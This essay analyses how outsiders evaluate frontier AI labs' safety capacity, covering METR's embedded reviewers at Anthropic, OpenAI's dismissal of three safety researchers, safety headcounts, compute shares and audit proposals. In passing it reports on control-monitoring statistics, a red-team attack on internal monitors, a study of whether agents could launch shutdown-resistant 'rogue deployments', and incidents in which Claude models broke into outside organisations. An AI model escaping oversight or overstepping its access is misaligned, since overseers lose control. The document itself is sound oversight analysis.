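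Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that alerts wait three days for a reviewer. Apollo has access to the monitoring systems, so it could probably confirm this from the records. If the employee adds that a director refused in June to hire more reviewers, the proof may be in an email or a budget file that Apollo has no right to see. Findings about capacity are therefore more likely than findings about a model to depend on OpenAI's attestation.

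### Three dismissals

In October, it became less certain that employees would tell Apollo such things. On the first of the month, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believed OpenAI had actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking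 intellectual property, which he denies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports both accounts.

On 8 October the three dismissed researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They feared that the dismissals, and what OpenAI had told people about them, had made colleagues less willing to speak freely. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. They maintained that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

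OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described, and that the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full statement, which gives no details of the breach.

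Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI can't let evaluators in unless it can also punish people who leak, and it may have good reasons for not publishing details about former employees. But whichever account is right, a cautious colleague will tell the next evaluator less if the person whose job was to talk to METR could lose that job over how he did it, without learning which conversation was the problem.

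All three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were bargaining with OpenAI for small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why the talks were necessary when Altman had already committed the company publicly, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly.

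An employee who tells Apollo about a staff shortage has little legal protection. The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 probably doesn't cover conversations with an assessor the company has hired.

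## METR's staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR broader terms than any of OpenAI's four assessors received, and it had a written policy on outside review months earlier. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, took effect on 24 February. It introduced the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess the dangers its current models pose and how well its safeguards work. It also introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of Anthropic's goals for improving its work on security, alignment, safeguards and policy.

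### What outsiders must review

A reviewer assessing Anthropic's capacity to keep AI safe would ask for the Roadmap first. In it, Anthropic plans to "resource and complete" ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-equipped attackers. It also wants to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems. Anthropic says it publishes such goals because safety work often competes with commercial priorities for people and money, and a public goal puts pressure on the company to provide them.

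But Anthropic only has to get outside review for its Risk Reports. It grades its own progress on the Roadmap, whose goals it says are "not hard commitments". A Risk Report needs outside review only if two conditions hold. First, it must cover a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 means one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Second, Anthropic must have redacted so much that a safety researcher couldn't judge the report's conclusions from the public version. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, decides whether the redactions are that heavy.

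In April the Trust gained the power to request an outside review itself and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) pointed out that the Trust had not requested one for the August Risk Report.

A Risk Report must mention changes to the Roadmap and any goals Anthropic missed, so an outside reviewer would read about these. For models that can automate AI research, the policy's summary table also calls for Risk Reports to give the status of the security projects and the logging, subject to outside review. Compulsory review therefore covers some capacity-building, but only after Anthropic concludes that its models have reached that threshold.

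Self-grading has already proved limited. On 2 April, less than six weeks after the policy took effect, Anthropic announced that it had met two Roadmap goals by launching the security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed ones, which is a reasonable way to run a plan. But Anthropic did not disclose in the announcement how many engineers were assigned to the security projects, so readers could not judge how large the effort was.

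The policy mentions resources in one other place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, must oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to it. About once a year, Anthropic hires an outsider to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic limits this audit to procedure and excludes "substantive outcomes", so the auditor could confirm that the officer had reviewed the safety budget, but not that it was big enough.

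### METR's earlier reviews

METR started reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments a year before the two announced their arrangement to embed METR staff. In October 2025 METR (2025) assessed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. It read the full report and a draft critique by an internal team, and interviewed key employees. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy.

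Later that month METR published the results of a controls audit. One of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates* (2026).

In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's evidence included five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR then reviewed changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

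In the sabotage and research reviews, METR assessed the argument in a document Anthropic had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR chose the question itself. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

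METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that in February and March the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means for one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier deals. But any company could have withdrawn silently before clearing its information for publication, and each could redact what it had supplied. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A comparison would have been the most useful part for someone reviewing the capacity to keep AI safe, because METR had non-public information on how four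 rivals monitored their AI.

### What the six can see and publish

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters reported that their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The limit on privileged information could matter after an incident, because a company whose lawyers run the investigation may be able to claim privilege over much of it.

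Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content. METR could presumably publish a finding that a safety team was too small, since that would concern Anthropic's practices, but the announced terms don't require METR to check whether safety teams are large enough.

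METR is in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

These terms are much better than those Anthropic sought at the start of the month, if the two people who spoke to Reuters were right. They said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, although Dario Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control" in September. By 8 October, according to one of the sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. One of the sources also described measures under discussion to protect trade secrets,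 such as having employees observe the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working at two laboratories at once.

Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms until they had established a working relationship. This is a sensible precaution against errors and leaks, but it gives new firms that want the same independence a reason not to annoy Anthropic early on.

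An observer in the room would hinder a capacity review more than a test of a model, because a manager's presence might change an employee's answer about whether her team is short of people but wouldn't change how a model behaves. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Reuters doesn't report whether Anthropic agreed to them.

### SecureBio and Accenture

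SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter of the August Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons, and has published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said that afterwards it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish.

That chapter gives an example of what a narrow review may miss. Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). SecureBio can judge how much danger the gap created, but the reason it went unnoticed for so long may have to do with other things, such as how many people test the classifiers and how often. An evaluator that reviews only one chapter and needs Anthropic's permission to publish is badly placed to investigate that.

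Accenture's role is broader but less settled. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate models, attack them and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025.

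In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to arrangements like this, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic has only partly answered this objection. It acknowledges that the standards for evaluators' funding, access and reporting are unsettled, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that "independence and transparency are critical".

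Anthropic has stricter rules for organisations that review its Risk Reports. A reviewer may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it should not be a team whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Accenture would easily satisfy the second rule because it has many other clients. It's less clear that it would satisfy the first, because a joint business group presumably does better when Anthropic's models sell. But the rules don't cover embedded evaluation, so Accenture doesn't have to meet them unless it also reviews Risk Reports. Anthropic could remove much of the objection by applying them to embedded evaluation too.

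### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study was separate from the embedded arrangement and began before it, but it is the best evidence so far of what deep access can produce. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages and published a redacted version on 5 November.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

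METR also judged more broadly, from the rest of its evidence, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to METR's list, quoted by thezvi, that evidence includes data on training efficiency and computing power, headcount, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

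METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the present acceleration. Its best guess is that AI use accounts for about 80 per cent of it, but METR is very uncertain about that number. Employees told METR that AI mostly assisted them and rarely made important contributions on its own.

In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, projects might finish only about twice as fast. For example, if half the time on a project goes on work that AI speeds up twelvefold, and the other half on waiting for training runs that take as long as ever, the project needs about 54 per cent of the original time, which makes it a little less than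 twice as fast.

The estimate may be too high because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. It could be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Its staff also disagreed among themselves, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

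Readers can't resolve those disagreements, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Under the study's terms, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the conclusions depended on it. The conclusions did depend on redacted material.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. The second reason is serious because a faster race would increase the danger METR was measuring. It would be a weaker reason to hide the size of a safety team, since disclosing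 that would not show rivals how to build better models.

### The disputed threshold

A doubling matters because Anthropic's policy uses the same figure as its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not present herself as an author of the study, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed this threshold. In August the company had said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Alongside its study, METR reviewed public and private versions of the August Risk Report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

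The policy's wording is compatible with both positions. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant a doubling of the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. In the revised policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency, so models improve as if the company had scaled up its computing power ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

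The threshold also excludes acceleration from other causes, such as more staff or computing power. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the measured increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is below the threshold. At the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives about 2.4 times, well above it. The baselines also differ, which could change the result. Version 3.0 compared current progress with 2018 to 2024, while METR compared it with March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra may be right, but METR's public figures aren't enough to confirm it.

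McCandlish promised on 5 November to publish Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its policy. He and the chief executive have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they conclude that Anthropic has crossed the threshold, it must get outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report, and the report should cover the status of the security and logging projects. Anthropic would not automatically have to pause, but it has promised to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors can make such a case and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

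### Whether safety work kept pace

METR's study had three main questions: whether progress had accelerated, how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and what might slow it down. None of the published questions or findings concerns whether Anthropic's safety work also accelerated.

This is a large omission for assessing capacity. Suppose a safety team needs a year to build and test a new safeguard. In that time, the models now advance as much as they used to in two years. The team could keep up if it had more people or if AI also doubled the speed of the team's work. Anthropic can fairly say that its safety researchers use the same models as everyone else.

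But METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and much safety research isn't well specified. A program can check whether code runs faster, but it is much harder to check whether a model that behaves well in tests would behave well elsewhere. AI may therefore speed up safety research less. If so, the gap between what the models can do and what the safety team understands will grow even as both improve.

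METR was well placed to examine this because it had headcounts, figures on training compute in many domains and access to senior staff. With the same records for safety teams, it could have compared the growth of safety work and capabilities work, and it could have asked safety researchers how long they waited for computing time. The study came out in the same month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast, despite Amodei's call for a slowdown. A finding that safety work had fallen behind would please them less, so the study is a poor test of how Anthropic would treat a finding it disliked.

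### Whether six people are enough

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He pointed out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. His better argument was that employees' access gives the six everything employees produce, and that six people who also have to design their own tests will spend most of their time keeping up with it. In his experience, two security auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, but their report then gives false assurance about the rest.

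If the job is to test every important model, these estimates support his view. Six people have about 1,300 working days a year. At 240 days of testing per model, the estimate based on the European code's example, the team could test five models a year if it did nothing else. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October. At that rate it would train about nine a year, and testing them would take 2,160 working days. METR also has other work at Anthropic, including an inquiry into the incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations, though it could give that work to other people.

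The objection is less convincing for a review of capacity. The acceleration study took 11 weeks and about 15 interviews, with substantial help from two Anthropic researchers. A study of whether safety staff and computing power had kept up would need similar records and perhaps less analysis, since counting people is easier than explaining why a benchmark score rose. Six evaluators could probably finish one such study in a quarter if they chose to do it and Anthropic supplied the budgets.

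METR could probably afford a larger team, since its *Updates* reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Krell would judge the arrangement by whether Anthropic admits more evaluators as its models become more capable. METR estimates that those models now advance as far in one year as they used to in two. If that is right, a team that stays at six will have to leave more unread each quarter.

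## Counting safety staff, computing power and research from outside

METR got its figures on headcount and computing power from inside Anthropic. Other outsiders have to rely on company announcements, employees' online posts and what former staff tell journalists. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fixed share of its computing power to safety research, but nobody outside the company was responsible for checking whether it kept the promise.

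### OpenAI's 20 per cent

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team, called Superalignment, that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The company promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

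This wording could mean very different amounts. Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 chips by July 2023. It could set aside 200 of them for all four years, which makes 800 chip-years, or it could provide 200 chip-years in total by using 50 chips at a time. Both readings count only the chips secured by that July, so if OpenAI owned 10,000 chips by 2027, even the larger amount would be 2 per cent of them. OpenAI also promised the chips to the problem rather than to the team, and it expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

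For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people. One said the team never learned which reading of the promise was right, and all of them said it never got close to 20 per cent. The team drew on the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on the board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough influence to win chips for it. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

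Fortune's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. But Leike had made similar claims under his own name when he resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25, less than a year after announcing it, and reassigned its members.

Even so, a compliance auditor in May 2024 might not have been able to report a breach. OpenAI had until July 2027 to comply, and under one of the readings the team considered, most of the computing power would come in the fourth year. A capacity reviewer would have had an easier job, because the refused requests showed that researchers were short of chips. One source said the shortage had held up the team's more ambitious ideas. But no outsider had a right to see those requests. Europe's code, which lists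 computing power among the resources a developer must allocate appropriately, did not exist yet.

### 373 people

Headcounts are no easier to get. In early 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for figures on their safety staff, and they declined. She then asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate, which she published in March (Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. It identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, which is at most about 3.4 per cent of an estimated workforce of more than 11,000.

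The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai deliberately included people who might work on safety under generic titles such as "member of technical staff". It also included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, schemes that pay people for reporting flaws. Some of these people aren't employees, so including them inflates the share. But the firm could not find anyone who doesn't describe their work online, and people who guard model weights have good reason to keep their work private.

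The companies that responded said the estimate was too low, according to Mint's version of the column. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its safety staff "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of all its key teams' work. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and Google DeepMind said it had an extensive team across the company. xAI did not respond, and none of the four supplied a better number.

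The companies are probably right that Glass.ai missed people, but only a very large undercount would change its findings much. If it found only one in three, the true total would be about 1,100, or 10 per cent of the workforce. Judging whether 10 per cent is too few also requires some account of the work those people have to do.

A narrower definition of safety staff gives a much smaller number. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts only technical safety researchers, and lists 15 at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Glass.ai's total leaves 254 people for those two companies and xAI together. Hiring between the two counts may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from the different definitions.

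### Anthropic's 6 per cent

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes three measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic's Roadmap had set goals for safety work, but these measures are quantities that people could track from year to year.

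Anthropic sampled its use of computing power in the week of 13 to 20 July. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Of the computing power used for research driven by AI agents, the share was about 12 per cent. Safety work here includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

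Two reports misstated these figures. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6 and 12 per cent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", but the figures are shares of research computing only, and they cover safety research as well as monitoring. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took the 12 per cent to be the share of research computing that AI-driven work used, which would make it a figure about automation. Mint, Infobae and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* all support reading it as a figure about safety.

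Safety's share of computing power depends on the total it is measured against. If Anthropic used half its computing power to serve customers, safety's 6 per cent of research computing would be 3 per cent of the whole. Because safety got 12 per cent of the research computing that agents drove, it must have got less than 6 per cent of the rest. If agents drove a quarter of research computing, safety's share of the rest would be 4 per cent.

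Anthropic called its estimates conservative and warned that computing power is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise. A researcher who spends a week reading transcripts uses very little computing power, while training a large model uses an enormous amount. Safety's share of computing power could therefore fall sharply in a week when a big training run starts, even if nobody has cut the safety budget. Anthropic plans to publish the measures regularly, and a year of figures would be much more useful than one week in July.

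Its figures on oversight may be more useful to someone reviewing capacity. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A second monitor read the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 a week reached a human.

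So a person looks at one flagged transcript in 2,000. The automated review may be so good that only 50 a week deserve a person's attention, or the staff may have time for only about 50. The published figures fit both explanations. The second would be a shortfall like the one facing the hypothetical company with ten alert reviewers.

### The AI Safety Index

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gathers evidence on AI companies and has outside experts grade them. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety means a company's preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

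The staff collected company documents, research papers, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. Seven experts in AI research and governance, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley, then graded the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades into a score for each domain, then averaged those scores into an overall grade, using the American scale where an A is worth 4.

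| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

Several indicators bear on a company's capacity to keep AI safe. In the existential safety domain, the experts consider whether a company publishes relevant safety research, gives outside researchers money or access to models, and monitors its own internal use of AI. The governance domain covers the company's legal structure and whether employees can safely report concerns. The safety frameworks domain includes an indicator on risk governance, which covers who is responsible for each risk and whether the company's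 culture favours safety.

None of the 37 counts safety staff or measures their computing power. The survey includes questions about safety teams, and the experts evidently notice when a company seems to lack one. The Institute recommends that xAI build a substantial safety team because it found no evidence of a meaningful one. But it has no way to tell whether an existing team is big enough or only half the size it should be.

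The overall grade also gives openness as much weight as preparation: information sharing, where Anthropic does best (B+), counts the same as existential safety, where it does worst (D+). Companies can earn credit in the information domain for answering the Institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Neither shows the public whether a company has enough people to watch its agents, even if both are worth doing.

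The Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are true and that it often can't distinguish bad practice from secrecy. A company with a large but secret safety team would therefore score badly. The Institute did not try to grade spending on the protection of model weights, because companies rarely disclose it, and it concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture. xAI's grade fell from a D to an F this summer. The company also stopped answering the survey, which may explain part of the fall.

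### Robinson on culture

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI around the time it dismissed the three safety researchers, wrote an essay about culture in The Atlantic. He had led the drafting of the company's current safety framework and overseen its safety reports on 12 frontier launches. He argued that the rules weren't enough and that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws," in a passage that thezvi quotes.

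Robinson objects to how OpenAI approaches problems before it has any rule to apply to them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* explains that the company relies on what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when something goes wrong. Robinson thinks this approach comes from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he contrasts it with nuclear power and aviation, where layers of redundancy keep a single mistake from becoming a disaster.

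Robinson wants AI companies to rely more on safety experts from other fields. He also wants scientists to find out how to make models behave well when nobody is watching, before companies build much more capable systems. In three and a half years at OpenAI he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. An outsider could count such people from their CVs, but a company could do well on that count by hiring twenty of them and still ignore their advice.

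OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it is working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring (Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). But Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". Another employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment, arguing that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, the company found that out by releasing models. Miles Brundage, a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, regrets helping to spread the term "iterative deployment". He thinks a company learns nothing extra by shipping a model with flaws it already knows about.

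In an interview on The Ezra Klein Show, Robinson said that alignment is a problem of science and not of engineering, and "it's not that we haven't got the resources". If he is right, a company could have all the researchers and chips it asked for and still not know how to make its models safe, so measuring its capacity by counting researchers and chips would miss the main danger.

This is right, but it applies much more to the second of his changes, redundancy, than to the first. Nobody can say how many researchers it takes to make a discovery, but redundancy requires a fairly predictable number of extra people. A second person who checks the first one's decisions, or a team on call at night, appears on the payroll. A company that ran its tests like a busy airport would need more staff than one that didn't, and an examiner could see whether it had them.

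### Who counts as safety staff

The share of a developer's staff who work on safety depends on which groups are counted. A hypothetical developer with 3,000 employees has 60 researchers working on alignment and interpretability, 40 people who test models for dangerous capabilities, and 50 who monitor models and read alerts. Another 120 guard its networks and model weights, and 30 work on safety policy. It also has 200 product engineers who each spend a fifth of their time on safeguards.

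| Who counts | People | Share of workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability researchers | 60 | 2% |
| … and testers | 100 | 3.3% |
| … and monitoring staff | 150 | 5% |
| … and security staff | 270 | 9% |
| … and policy staff | 300 | 10% |
| … and the product engineers' time on safeguards | 340 | 11.3% |
| … or every product engineer as a whole person | 500 | 16.7% |

The largest share is more than eight times the smallest, though the staff are the same in each case. A critic could accurately quote 2 per cent and the company 17 per cent. The share also depends on the denominator. If the critic divided the 60 researchers by the company's 1,500 technical staff, their share would double to 4 per cent. If the company hired 1,000 salespeople, the 60 researchers would fall to 1.5 per cent of the workforce, even though their work had not changed.

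Job titles make this worse, because Glass.ai and other outsiders depend on them. If the company renamed 90 of its reliability engineers "AI safety engineers", the share of safety staff counted by title would rise by three percentage points. A count can also be too low. When OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team, some of its 25 members may have continued similar work in other departments, where a count by team would miss them. Anthropic's objection that its safety work is spread across teams should therefore be taken seriously. But a company that makes this objection should be able to say roughly how much time those teams spend on safety, and Anthropic gave no such estimate.

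### Inputs and results

A bigger team doesn't necessarily get better results. Olson says a core team of about a dozen people, in a company of about 4,000, did most of the work on protein folding that won Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind a Nobel Prize. She uses the example to show how much publicity companies get from small humanitarian projects, but it also shows that a small group with a well-chosen problem and enough chips can achieve a great deal.

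AI agents weaken the link further. In April 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which nine agents worked on an open-ended safety research problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. No headcount would include the agents, and $18,000 is too small to be noticeable in a large developer's computing budget. However, Anthropic chose a task with a clear score, and much safety research has no such score.

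*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether people can still oversee the research as it accelerates. One proposed measure is capital's share of spending on AI research, which would show money moving from salaries to machines. As spending shifts this way, the number of safety staff will become a weaker indicator of how much safety research a company does.

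Headcounts remain more useful for monitoring, because a dozen brilliant people may solve a research problem but can't read 4,000 alerts a day.

Some research makes models both safer and more capable. OpenAI's 2023 announcement describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as an alignment technique. People rate a model's answers, and the model learns to give answers they prefer. This also makes a chatbot much more pleasant to use, so a company would pay for it even if it cared nothing about safety. The Superalignment team's main goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, which could presumably do other AI research too.

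Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to draw the line for a different reason: they want to limit the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities. They expect companies to redescribe their work to escape the limit. They accept that the boundary is fuzzy and prefer to count doubtful work as capabilities research. The same rule would suit a measure of safety work, since it would give a minimum that a company couldn't easily inflate. Their approach also largely ignores work that uses little computing power. That is sensible for a limit on computing, but a measure of safety capacity should still count such work, which includes reading transcripts.

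### What an auditor inside could establish

Outsiders can already estimate how much computing power a developer has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives estimates for five companies, but each estimate combines the computing power used for research, training and serving customers. Separating these uses requires internal records. Lifland (2026) proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies regularly report how much computing power goes to AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports.

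Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out how an auditor might check what a company uses its computing power for. The company would log every job its chips run, with the hours used, the person who started it, the model and the data. Dean and Larsen think a company under pressure could cheat the basic version of this system, but that further measures would limit the error to about 6 per cent. In their example, a slowdown cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of computing power, which an auditor could easily detect. Safety work uses a much smaller share. If the error is 6 per cent of all computing power, it could be as large as an entire safety budget like Anthropic's.

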